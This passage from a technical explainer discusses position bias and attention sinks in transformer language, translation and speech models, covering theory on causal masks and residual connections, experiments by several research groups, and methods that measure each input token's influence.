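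The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The networks have only attention layers, with one head per layer. They lack the feed-forward networks that follow attention in a real Transformer, and they lack residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output. Wu and colleagues also assume that the matrices that produce queries and keys stay below a fixed size in all layers, and that the accumulated product of the value matrices stays bounded. These bounds keep the attention scores within a fixed range, so the softmax never gives a visible token a weight near zero, which guarantees that $\varepsilon$ exists. This version of the theorem also omits position encoding, so the bias comes from the mask alone.

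Limiting how far back a token can attend slows the process but doesn't stop it. If each token attends only to itself and the few tokens just before it, the first token's content still moves forward one window at a time, and its share still approaches 1.

Wu and colleagues connect the result to attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention although they carry little content. In decoder-only models, the sink is usually the first token. Translation models have a sink at the end-of-sentence token, which this theorem does not explain.

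### What changes without the mask

In the two-way column of the table, the share of "The" stays at 0.33 regardless of the number of layers. Every token attends equally to all three tokens, so after the first layer all three vectors are the same mixture, and averaging them in later layers changes nothing.

Real attention weights are not equal, but the bias in a two-way encoder is still limited. In an attention-only network, the final shares are weighted averages of the rows of the first layer's attention table, since the formula for $P^{(t)}$ ends in $A^{(1)}$. With a causal mask, the first row gives all its weight to "The", and deeper layers move the average toward that row. A two-way encoder has no such row. If no token in its first layer gives "The" more than twice the weight it gives "witch", "The" cannot end up with more than twice the share of "witch" at any depth. Wu and colleagues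 use this argument in a proof about a different mask and do not apply it to two-way encoders, but it applies directly to them.

The mask therefore doesn't bias the encoder toward the start of its input. The decoder's causal mask applies only to the output, so the theorem predicts a bias toward the first output tokens. The trained weights of an encoder-decoder can still favor some positions.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) ran a test that bears on this prediction. They trained several models from scratch to read a list of 64 random nouns and repeat them all in any order. The training answers were randomly ordered, so a model that learned them exactly would start with each word equally often, about 1.6% of the time. The decoder-only models, two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama, recalled the lists almost perfectly but tended to start with words from the beginning of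 the list. T5 was about equally likely to start with any word, and it recalled words from all positions about equally well.

The theory predicts this result for a task that favors no position. The result also fits Coelho and colleagues' finding that their T5 model, before any training on retrieval, filled in masked spans equally well throughout the input. But T5 and GPT-2 differ in more than the attention mask, including in how they encode position, and Salvatore and colleagues did not train a T5 with a causal mask over its input.

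They also trained a recurrent encoder-decoder on the same task, and it strongly favored the beginning of the list. Having a separate encoder and decoder is therefore not enough to prevent lead bias. Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it is about attention weights, not a hidden state that a network updates word by word. The result is also the opposite of what Bahdanau and colleagues would expect, since they thought recurrent networks were most likely to lose the first words.

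When the GPT-2 models were trained to repeat only the last one to seven words of a list, they recalled later words better. When they learned this task together with full recall, their accuracy became U-shaped, higher at the start and end of the list than in the middle. Salvatore and colleagues trained T5 only on full recall, so their experiment doesn't show whether T5 would also learn a position preference from a task that rewards one.

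### A decoder reading an encoded input

Wu and colleagues also analyze the prefix mask, which is closer to an encoder-decoder. The first $K$ tokens, the prefix, can all attend to one another. Every later token can attend to the whole prefix and to the tokens between the prefix and itself. Raffel and colleagues used this mask in a decoder-only model, with the input as the prefix.

With a prefix mask, influence converges on the $K$ prefix tokens together instead of on the first one:

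$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P^{(t)}_{ik}=1,\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}P^{(t)}_{ik}\ge\kappa>0\quad\text{for every } k\le K$$

Each prefix token keeps at least a share $\kappa$, no matter how deep the network is. As this predicts, Wu and colleagues found attention sinks on all the prefix tokens in small trained networks with prefixes of two, four and six tokens. The theorem doesn't imply that the shares are equal, and $\kappa$ may be very small, so a large bias within the prefix is still possible.

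An encoder-decoder resembles a single stack of layers that reads the input as a prefix. In both, the input tokens attend to one another in both directions, and each output token attends to all of the input and to the earlier output. Applying Wu and colleagues' theorem to an encoder-decoder is still an inference, because the theorem covers a single stack, where the prefix vectors change from layer to layer. In an encoder-decoder, every decoder layer reads the same final encoder vectors.

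Adding decoder layers doesn't seem to strengthen a preference for some input tokens over others. Suppose the first output token gives a quarter of its attention to each of three encoded tokens and a quarter to itself. After one decoder layer, each input token has a share of 0.25 in the output token. After two layers the share is 0.31, because the output token's own quarter now contains input content too, and after three it is 0.33. The decoder relies more on the input as depth grows, but the three input tokens keep equal shares. If the decoder gave one of them twice the weight of another in every layer, that token would keep twice the share, so the preference would come from the attention scores and would not grow with depth.

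### How position encodings can create a preference

Attention alone carries no information about word order, so a two-way encoder can favor a position directly only through its position encoding. A model can also favor the opening indirectly, through words or special tokens that usually appear there.

A position encoding that depends only on the distance between two tokens doesn't have to favor either end. Suppose each token in "The green witch" gives half as much weight to a neighbor as to itself, and a quarter as much to a token two places away. With two-way attention and many layers, the tokens' shares of influence on the output settle at 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. The first and last tokens have equal shares, and "green" has slightly more because it has neighbors on both sides.

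An encoding that also distinguishes before from after, as T5's learned numbers do, can shift the shares toward one end of the input. If each token gave twice as much weight to every earlier token as to itself or any later one, the shares would settle at 0.41 for "The", 0.32 for "green" and 0.27 for "witch". This acts like a soft causal mask, except that the first token's share stops at 0.41 instead of growing toward 1. These examples illustrate what is possible, and the T5 heads that Chi and colleagues plotted are not evidence of such a shift.

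In one-way models, an encoding that favors nearby tokens works against the causal mask. Wu and colleagues analyze a decay mask, which lowers the score of a token by $m$ for each position that it lies further back. In a single layer, the weight of a token $x$ positions back falls off like $e^{-xm}$. Over many layers, though, a distant token has more routes through which to contribute, and the total influence is roughly

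$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-xm}$$

where the first factor counts the routes. This expression peaks at about $x=t/(e^{m}-1)$. With $m=0.8$, the value in their experiments, the most influential token is about 10 positions back after 12 layers and 20 positions back after 24. Deeper networks look further back, and a stronger decay keeps them closer. Rotary encoding, which Coelho and colleagues used in their T5 retriever, has a similar but much weaker effect in this analysis. A two-way encoder has no mask for the decay to work against.

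Learned absolute encodings, which BART uses, can create a preference more directly. The model has a separate vector for each position, and training updates the vector for position 900 only when an input is at least 900 tokens long. If few training inputs are that long, the vectors for late positions stay close to their random starting values. Positions beyond the model's maximum have no vector, which is why Chi and colleagues note that such models must stay within the training length.

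Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, measured how much position numbers matter. They gave models the same sentences but numbered the words from, for example, 101 rather than 1, without adding text before the sentence or changing the distances between words. The test was whether the models rated a grammatical sentence as more likely than an ungrammatical one. BART, GPT-2 and OPT, another decoder-only model, did much worse with shifted numbers. GPT-2 scored more than 70% of the sentences as most natural when they started at the usual position. RoBERTa, an encoder-only model with learned absolute encodings, still performed well.

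Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues trained all four kinds of model on three language tasks with shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300, then tested each version on every shift. Average scores dropped when the test shift differed from the training shift. They were also lower when training and test used the same nonzero shift than when both used a shift of 0.

For a summarizer, this suggests that a sentence 700 tokens into an article might get a worse vector than the same sentence at the top, which would be a reason to rely on the top even if both were equally important. Sinha and colleagues did not test summaries, and their scores for BART don't separate the encoder from the decoder. RoBERTa's result shows that learned absolute encodings don't always cause trouble, so how often a model met late positions in training may matter as much as the type of encoding. T5 avoids this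 particular problem because renumbering the words doesn't change the distances between them, so its attention scores stay the same.

### Training small networks on biased data

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks, which let them control both the data and the mask. Each input contained eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of the item in the same class as the query. The test used classes absent from training, so the network had to find the answer in the input.

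When the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training inputs, networks with a causal mask were still biased toward the beginning. Adding layers strengthened this bias, whichever position encoding the networks used. The decay mask and the rotary encoding moved some of the focus toward recent items, the decay mask more strongly, as the theory predicts.

They then put the matching item first or last in every training input, with equal probability, and compared two-layer networks with and without the mask:

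| Mask | Position encoding | Preference after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear preference |
| Causal | None | Beginning only |
| None | Sine waves or rotary | Beginning and end |
| Causal | Sine waves or rotary | Beginning and end |

The networks without a mask are the closest to an encoder. With a position encoding, they learned to favor whichever positions held the matching item in training, including the middle when it was always there. Accuracy was U-shaped only after training on inputs with answers at both ends, so two-way attention can produce the lost-in-the-middle pattern when it is trained on such data.

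This supports the explanation that position bias in news summarizers and retrievers starts with the training data. However, the networks in the experiment are tiny, and they process the query and the items in one stack, so they lack cross-attention.

According to Wu and colleagues, a causal mask without a position encoding allows a network to learn a preference for the beginning but not for the end. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* reports a retrieval experiment with a different result. TinyLlama, a decoder-only model, came to favor the end of documents after training on questions about endings, even without any position encoding. Trained language models probably have other clues to position. TinyLlama represents a document by its last token, and real text has boundaries between its parts. Wu and colleagues' small networks had few such clues, so their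 inability to learn a preference for the end may not carry over to full-size models.

### Why large models don't collapse onto the first token

The prediction that influence converges on the first token doesn't match measurements of large decoder-only models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten pre-trained models with 28 to 80 layers. The researchers measured how much a small change in each input token changed the probability of the model's next word, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. Influence was spread broadly and often U-shaped. Blanking out tokens, a second way to measure influence, supported the comparison.

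Their explanation is the residual connections that the first theory leaves out. A real layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so each token keeps much of its own content. They model a layer as a mixture of the two:

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which passes every token on unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention in layer $t$. Setting $\lambda_t$ to 1 gives Wu and colleagues' theory. With $\lambda_t=0.1$ in every layer of the three-token example, the share of "The" in the context of "witch" is 0.10 after three layers, compared with 0.79 when $\lambda_t=1$. It takes 36 layers to reach 0.77.

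Whether the collapse happens depends on the sum of the $\lambda_t$. If the sum grows without limit, as it does with any fixed positive $\lambda$, the first token's share still approaches 1. If the sum stays finite, every token keeps some of its own content, however many layers there are. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the first layer and halves in each later layer, "witch" in the three-token example always keeps at least 0.47 of its own content. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that real models have a finite sum. A 36-layer model may have too few layers, and mix too little in each, to get near the limit.

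They estimated $\lambda_t$ for each model from the sizes of the vectors on the two paths, without using the measured influence, and then compared the predicted influence profiles with the measured ones. On a scale where 1 would mean moving all the influence from one end of the input to the other, the distance between the two profiles averaged 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 with $\lambda$ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the estimated values. For BLOOM, the largest model at 176 billion parameters, the distance fell from 0.65 to 0.11.

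This is strong evidence that the attention-only theory leaves out something important about large models. In the newer theory, the causal mask still pushes influence toward the beginning, but residual connections and encodings that favor nearby tokens push it toward the end. The U shape comes from the balance between them. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open whether this pattern of influence causes the drop in accuracy for information in the middle.

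Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured influence layer by layer in four decoder-only models predicting the next word after ten-word windows. The weight on the last two words rose with depth, from about 0.3–0.4 in early layers to nearly all of it in the last, while the weight on the first two words was greatest in early layers. This seems to contradict the attention-only theory, but it is weaker evidence against a collapse than the comparison by Herasimchyk and colleagues, because the measure assigns weight to the position where information sits in a given layer, not to the word it came from. A decoder-only model reads its prediction from the last position, so the last layer would score this way even if the vector there held only the first word's content.

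Both studies cover only causal models, so the following prediction for two-way encoders is an inference from the formula. Residual connections would also help each token keep its own content in a two-way encoder, but they have no direction, so they would not favor the beginning or the end. A decoder could then find the content of a late sentence in the vectors at that sentence's position.

### T5Gemma 2: one attention step for input and output

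Google DeepMind released T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder model, in December 2025. Its developers copied the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, into both an encoder and a decoder, then trained the result further (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025, *T5Gemma 2*). The encoder uses two-way attention and rotary position encoding.

The decoder is unusual. In the original Transformer, each decoder layer first attends to the earlier output and then attends to the encoded input in a separate step. T5Gemma 2 does both at once. If $X$ holds the decoder's vectors and $H$ the encoder's, the keys and values come from the two lists joined together:

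$$Q=XW_q,\qquad K=[X;H]\,W_k,\qquad V=[X;H]\,W_v$$

One softmax divides each output token's attention among the input and output tokens, and a mask hides later output tokens. An output token that gives a quarter of its attention to itself therefore has three quarters left for all the other tokens it can see. In a test on an earlier version of the model, with two billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder, merging self-attention and cross-attention saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average score from 47.8 to 47.5.

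Competition with output tokens for attention doesn't by itself favor any part of the input. The ratio between the weights of two input tokens depends only on their own scores, so a longer output can reduce the total weight on the input without changing the balance between its beginning and end. Rotary encoding might change that balance. If the rotation also applies to the encoded tokens in this merged step, their scores depend on their distance from the output token, which could favor some parts of the input. T5's original cross-attention has no such distance term.

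Zhang and colleagues report better long-input scores than for Gemma 3, although they trained T5Gemma 2 on inputs of at most 16,000 tokens. These are the scores of the largest pre-trained versions on RULER and MRCR, two sets of long-input tests:

| Test | Input length in tokens | Gemma 3 4B | T5Gemma 2 4B-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 32,000 | 66.8 | 81.7 |
| RULER | 128,000 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MRCR | 32,000 | 46.5 | 49.4 |
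| MRCR | 128,000 | 37.8 | 39.8 |

After light instruction tuning, T5Gemma 2 scored 39.5 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, below the instruction-tuned Gemma 3's 46.9, but it scored higher on the other three tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong long-input results to the two-way encoder and cross-attention, a hypothesis that needs tests with the answer at different positions in the input. T5Gemma 2 also has an advantage in size, with about 3.2 billion parameters in the encoder and the same number in the decoder.

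Zhang and colleagues report one score for each test and input length and do not break the scores down by position. T5Gemma 2's score on RULER at 128,000 tokens is almost exactly 57.5. A model could average 57.5 by scoring 100 when the answer was in the first half of the input and 15 when it was in the second, or by doing equally well at every position.

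## Translation models that attend to the end-of-sentence token

If attention scores can make a decoder favor part of its input, that preference should be visible in the cross-attention weights. Researchers often plot these weights for translation models to see which source word each output word came from. For NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, the plot shows the decoder attending mostly to the end-of-sentence token, which has no meaning of its own.

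In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) used the 600-million-parameter version of the model to translate 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. They sorted the source tokens into four groups and added up the cross-attention each group received across all layers, heads and output steps. The special tokens are almost entirely the end-of-sentence token, which follows the last word of every source sentence. A language tag is a token that names the language of the text.

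| Target language | Content tokens | Special tokens | Punctuation | Language tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On average, the end-of-sentence token received about 83% of the attention and the content tokens about 12%. On 200 source sentences translated into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, content tokens received 17% to 20%. Two passages elsewhere in the paper contradict the table, one giving content tokens 30–35% and the other giving the language tag 40–45%. These passages are probably mistakes, because the table agrees with the abstract and roughly with the results for the other four languages.

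Mutisya and Mugane propose filtering these weights before analyzing them. Their filter sets the weights on special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero, then rescales the remaining weights at each output step so that they add up to 1. To measure its effect, they compared each sentence's average attention with an even spread over the source tokens. The similarity rose from 36.7% to 70.7% when the decoder worked from the correct translation, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it worked from its own output.

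Most of that rise follows arithmetically from removing one heavily weighted token. If one token in a 22-token sentence has a weight of 0.83 and the others share the rest equally, the weights are 26% similar to an even spread. Filtering out that token raises the similarity to 100%. The result shows that one token dominated the measure, but not that the filtered weights fall on the right words. Mutisya and Mugane checked that only by inspecting examples. The filter corrects only how a researcher reads the weights and leaves the model and its translations unchanged.

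### Why a decoder attends to a token without content

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a decoder has to attend to something even when the next output word depends very little on the source. After "ladies and", for example, the next word in an English sentence is almost certainly "gentlemen".

An attention head can't shrink the source's value vectors for a particular step, because they come from the encoder and stay the same throughout the translation while only the attention weights change. But if one source token has a value vector close to zero, the head can put most of its weight there and take in almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, therefore does not consider high attention alone enough to identify a sink. The defining feature is the mismatch between a token's large weight and its small contribution.

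This numerical example uses the sentence "The green witch arrived" and value vectors with two entries. At one output step, a head gives the end-of-sentence token a weight of 0.8, "witch" and "green" 0.1 each, and the other words almost nothing.

| Source token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 0.8 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.024, 0.032) | 0.04 |
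| "witch" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| "green" | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 |

The head's output is the sum of the three products, (0.324, 0.532). "Witch" contributes more than twelve times as much as the end-of-sentence token, although its weight is an eighth as large. If the two tokens swapped weights, the output would be (2.403, 3.304), more than six times as long. So the weight on the end-of-sentence token controls how much the source words contribute to the output.

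*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this argument for one-way self-attention. In its task, a layer must output the average of the preceding tokens at a marked trigger token and zero at every other position. A single softmax layer that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the contentless first token at every position without the trigger. If content tokens kept a noticeable share of the weight there, their value vectors would have to be almost zero to keep the output at zero, and the layer could then no longer produce the average at the trigger. ReLU attention can solve the task without a sink because its weights don't have to add up to 1.

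The proof doesn't cover cross-attention, but a translation decoder has a similar problem because it needs the source for some words and hardly at all for others.

### The evidence from value vectors

Mutisya and Mugane suggest the same explanation for NLLB-200 but did not measure the value vectors. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) had measured them in a much smaller model in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They trained a six-layer German–English Transformer on 1.9 million sentence pairs five times, from different random starting values. The value vector of the end-of-sentence token was almost zero in length in every attention head. In one of the five runs, the final full stop had this role instead, so the choice of token depends partly on chance in training.

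They also measured how much each output word depended on the source and how much on the text already written. They added a little random noise to the vectors of one text, left the other intact, and recorded how much the word's probability varied. In their example, a speech to a parliament, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the text already written, especially on "ladies", and the decoder's attention at that step went mostly to the end-of-sentence token and the full stop.

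Across the test set, these two closing tokens received more than half of the attention for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, 24% of nouns, 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. A preposition can often be predicted from the preceding word, as "for" can from "thanking", while a number has to come from the source. The pattern does not hold for all function words, however, since the share for determiners such as "the" was only 9.4%.

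Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the attention weights with a contribution decomposition, which they call ALTI+. In a Transformer, the result of cross-attention is added to the decoder's own vector, which carries the text already written. The new vector $y$ is therefore a sum of pieces $T_j$, one for each source token and one for the text already written, plus a constant. The share of piece $j$ is

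$$c_j=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-T_j\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-T_k\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A piece close to the final vector gets a large share, and a piece that leaves most of it unexplained gets a small one.

If the decoder's own vector in the witch example is (0.6, 0.8), and we ignore the rescaling that a real layer applies, the text already written has a share of 62%, "witch" 31%, "green" 4% and the end-of-sentence token 2%. Swapping the weights of "witch" and the end-of-sentence token lowers the share of the text already written to 20%. Ferrando and colleagues multiply the tables of shares layer by layer to follow influence through the whole model, much as Wu and colleagues multiplied attention weights.

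Ferrando and colleagues then compared the weight on the end-of-sentence token with the contribution of the text already written. The two were strongly correlated in almost every decoder layer, especially the last ones, while the end-of-sentence token contributed almost nothing. Some correlation is unavoidable when the token's value vector is near zero, so this result confirms the mechanism more than it provides separate evidence for it.

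Another check is whether a method finds the source word a human would link to each output word. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had improved on raw weights by ranking source words by the length of the weighted vector, shown in the last column of the table above. The scores below are alignment error rates for German–English models of the same design, measured against human links in 508 sentence pairs. Lower is better.

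| How the method picks the source word | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Largest attention weight | 47.7 |
| Longest weighted vector | 41.4 |
| Largest weight, ignoring the closing tokens | 39.3 |
| Largest share in the decomposition | 38.8 |

The gap between the last two methods is smaller than the variation between training runs. Mutisya and Mugane's filter does nearly the same thing as ignoring the closing tokens, so it is probably a reasonable way to find matching words. Even the best of these methods has a much higher error rate than the 21.0 of GIZA++, an older word-alignment program without a neural network. One reason is that a human links "gentlemen" to a German word that the decoder may hardly have used.

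But the filter hides how much total weight the decoder puts on the words. Suppose one output step has weights of 0.8 on the end-of-sentence token and 0.1 on each of two words, and another has 0.5 on each of the same two words. After filtering, both steps show 0.5 and 0.5, although the second puts five times as much weight on the words. In the raw plot, the weight on the end-of-sentence token shows how much the decoder relies on the source at all.

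### Reading position from attention weights

A plot of NLLB-200's average cross-attention by position would have a tall peak at the end of the source. If the value vector of the token at the peak is as short as in the German–English models, that token supplies almost no content, so the peak would not indicate a preference for late input. In a model with an attention sink at the start of the source, the same kind of plot would look like lead bias.

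Early tokens could also have more influence than later ones under equal attention weights if their value vectors were longer, since a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds more than the same weight on a vector of length 1. Testing for position bias therefore requires measuring how much each position contributes, including the end-of-sentence token.

The causal-mask theorem doesn't cover the encoded source, so a sink at its end needs another explanation. Mutisya and Mugane attribute the NLLB-200 sink to the vocabulary, because the end-of-sentence token occurs in every sentence. But so does the language tag at the start of the source, which receives about 2% of the attention. They suggest that the end-of-sentence token receives more because its place after the last word makes it a natural boundary marker, so their account still depends on position. They did not test this by moving the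 token.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tested models with a causal mask by replacing one token of a text with an end-of-sequence token at different positions. In the standard version of the model, the inserted token became the strongest attention sink in 88% to 95% of cases, even far from the start. Without it, the first token was a sink. Both a token's identity and its position therefore affect whether it becomes a sink in these models.

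### Methods that measure influence

In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) applied contribution decomposition to a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200. They translated 472,991 short English sentences into 164 languages. On average, the source contributed 39% and the text already written contributed the rest. If attention weights measured influence, content words, which receive 12% of the attention to the source, would contribute less than 5% of each prediction, which is hard to believe of a working translation model. The comparison is rough because the attention figures come from the smaller version and from other sentences.

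The source's share also varies from word to word. In examples from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced NLLB-200, the source's share was 35% for "idiots" in a translation from Wolof and 77% for "Nazis" in an accurate translation. Costa-jussà and colleagues treat a share below 40% as a warning that the model may have invented the word. This is a weak signal on its own, since 45% of the harmless translations of the words they studied also fell below 40%. They report only the source's total share, so their result doesn't show whether early source words count for more than late ones.

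The decomposition used by Ferrando and colleagues leaves out the feed-forward networks and the last step, which turns the decoder's vector into word probabilities. It therefore can't explain why the model chose one word over another.

A more direct approach is to delete or change part of the input and measure how the output probabilities change. For summarization, Suhara and Alikaniotis removed one article sentence at a time. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, applied this approach to encoder-decoder models that transcribe and translate speech. They blanked out random parts of the audio 20,000 times per recording and compared the effects with the cross-attention weights. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.63 for their two larger models. When they blanked out encoder vectors instead of audio, it rose to between 0.52 and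 0.75 across all three models.

Papi and colleagues say the first result shows that attention captures about half of the input's relevance. That overstates it, because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. They had already excluded the start and end tokens and adjusted the weights for sinks, so sinks are not the only reason weights and influence differ. The drawback of deletion is that it is slow. For the smallest model, the deletion tests on the audio took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while producing the transcripts and their attention weights took two and a half minutes.

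A third option is to change the attention weights but not the input. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) started a long dispute by showing that shuffling a model's attention weights often barely changes its output. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) found that, in German–English translation, a model with altered attention still produced 68% of the function words but only 21% of the content words. This fits the pattern in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's results that the weights matter most for words that have to come from the source.

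Attention weights can still show when a decoder has stopped using the source. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo et al., 2022) introduces a detector for hallucinations, which are translations whose content is unrelated to the source. The detector flags a translation if its attention pattern is far from uniform or far from the patterns in good translations. In hallucinations, most of the attention often falls on punctuation and the end-of-sentence token. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) finds that in fully detached translations, the decoder attends most to the same source token at every step. A detector based on this alone would rank a detached translation as more likely to be a hallucination than a correct one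 96% of the time.

The approach worked much less well for summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues' attention-based detector identified unfaithful summaries with about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% to 74% for a trained fact-checking model. A summarizer can attend to the right sentence and still misstate its content.

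## Speech and document translation: inputs longer than those in training

A summarizer can leave out most of an article, but a speech recognizer or translation model has to cover all of its input. Any skipped passage is an error, so detecting neglected input doesn't require human summaries. In both tasks, models often receive inputs much longer than those they trained on, because most training examples are single utterances or sentences.

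### A recognizer that tracked its place in the recording

*Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2015) adapted Bahdanau's translation model to speech. The encoder turns a recording into one vector per frame, a short slice of audio, and the decoder writes phonemes, the sounds that make up words. On TIMIT, a collection of recordings mostly under five seconds long, the model had a phoneme error rate of 18.7%, compared with 16.7% for the best conventional system in the paper's comparison.

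They had expected the model to struggle more, because of how it scores the frames:

$$e_{i,j}=w^{\top}\tanh\left(Ws_{i-1}+Vh_j+b\right)$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the score of frame $j$ at output step $i$, $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state after the previous step and $h_j$ is the encoder's vector for the frame. The model learns $w$, $W$, $V$ and $b$. As in the Transformer's formula, position can affect the score only through the vectors. Two frames with the same sound and similar surroundings should get nearly the same score, and long recordings contain many such pairs. Yet when a sound sequence occurred twice in a test utterance, the model did not confuse the two occurrences.

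To test a speech recognition model on longer inputs, Chorowski and colleagues joined up to 15 test utterances, either copies of one or different ones, into a single recording. They forced the decoder to output the correct phonemes and checked where its attention went. They counted a phoneme as aligned if 90% of the attention weight fell within its true time span, extended by 20 frames on each side. The model handled up to about 120 phonemes of repeated speech, or 150 of varied speech. In longer recordings, it aligned about the first 40 phonemes, then its attention jumped to the end and cycled over the last ten.

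Chorowski and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to track its approximate absolute location in the input, and that this worked only for the input lengths in its training data. A recurrent encoder's state could provide this information, since it can change steadily with distance from either end of the recording.

Another test supports their interpretation. They played the model one phrase seven times in a row and limited its attention to 75 frames on either side of the correct position. This window was wider than the phrase, so it always included parts of neighbouring copies. The model aligned the first two copies cleanly but began confusing copies at the third. A model that relied on sound alone should have confused them from the start.

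### Using the previous step's attention

Their fix was to feed the attention weights of the previous step into the scores for the next one:

$$f_i=F*\alpha_{i-1},\qquad e_{i,j}=w^{\top}\tanh\left(Ws_{i-1}+Vh_j+Uf_{i,j}+b\right)$$

The list $\alpha_{i-1}$ holds each frame's attention weight from the previous step. The star stands for convolution, which slides the ten learned filters in $F$, each 201 frames wide, along this list. The result, $f_{i,j}$, is ten numbers that describe how much attention the frames around $j$ just received. The matrix $U$ is also learned.

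Suppose the same sound occurs at frames 100 and 900, and the decoder has just attended to frame 95. The previous attention weights are close to zero around frame 900, so the new term adds almost nothing there. They are larger around frame 100, so the model can learn to raise the scores of frames just after its last focus. This rule depends on the distance from the last focus rather than from the start of the input, so it can work equally well at frame 5,000.

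The location-aware model had an error rate of 18.0% on single utterances. Spreading the attention over several frames lowered it to 17.6%. The location-aware model could align joined recordings of up to about 200 phonemes, but past that length it abruptly lost the alignment of almost every phoneme. Chorowski and colleagues suspected that the many irrelevant frames were taking weight from the relevant ones. When they limited attention to a window around the last focus, the model aligned nearly all the phonemes. With a wide window, its error rate was about 20% on recordings roughly ten times as long as those in training. The original model could not transcribe long recordings even with a narrow window.

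The fault in Chorowski's original model differs from lead bias. On short utterances, the model's attention followed the speech from beginning to end, with no preference for the opening. On long ones, it jumped to the end of the recording, so a plot of alignment against position would be U-shaped and could be mistaken for the "lost in the middle" effect. The output can still resemble lead bias, because a model tied to the positions it was trained on may drop later content and keep only the early part. Testing the same model on inputs within its training length helps to separate the two faults, since lead bias should remain and a fault caused by unfamiliar positions should disappear.

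### Missing words in long recordings

Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of End-to-End Models for Long-Form Speech Recognition*, found the same weakness in real recordings. They trained several recognizers on YouTube clips of at most 17.28 seconds and tested them on 296 videos of two to nine minutes, cut at silences into pieces lasting from a few seconds to a few minutes. The standard attention model had a word error rate of 67.1%, of which 63.2 points were deletions (spoken words missing from the transcript) and 3.1 were wrong words. Only about 8% of the words it didn't omit were wrong.

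Chiu and colleagues infer that attention models transcribe only part of a long utterance. They don't report which part, so the missing words could be at the end, in the middle or scattered throughout. Their result is strong evidence that these models perform poorly on long utterances, but not that they favor the beginning.

The length problem shows most clearly when the same model transcribes the same audio in shorter pieces:

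| Recognizer | Cut at silences only | At most 30 s | At most 16 s | Overlapping 8 s windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 67.1 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Attention that moves only forward | 18.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| RNN transducer | 12.0 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 12.3 |

The forward-only model in the table places its attention using bell curves whose centres can only move forward. Three other forward-only attention designs did much worse on the long pieces, with error rates of 49.4% to 61.8%. The RNN transducer steps through the audio and decides at each point whether to write something. It handled the long pieces best because it has no attention weights to spread over the whole recording, and cutting the pieces only removed useful context.

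With overlapping windows, the model processes every stretch of audio twice, which doubles the computation. Where the two transcripts disagree, the procedure keeps the word further from the edge of its window, where the model has more context.

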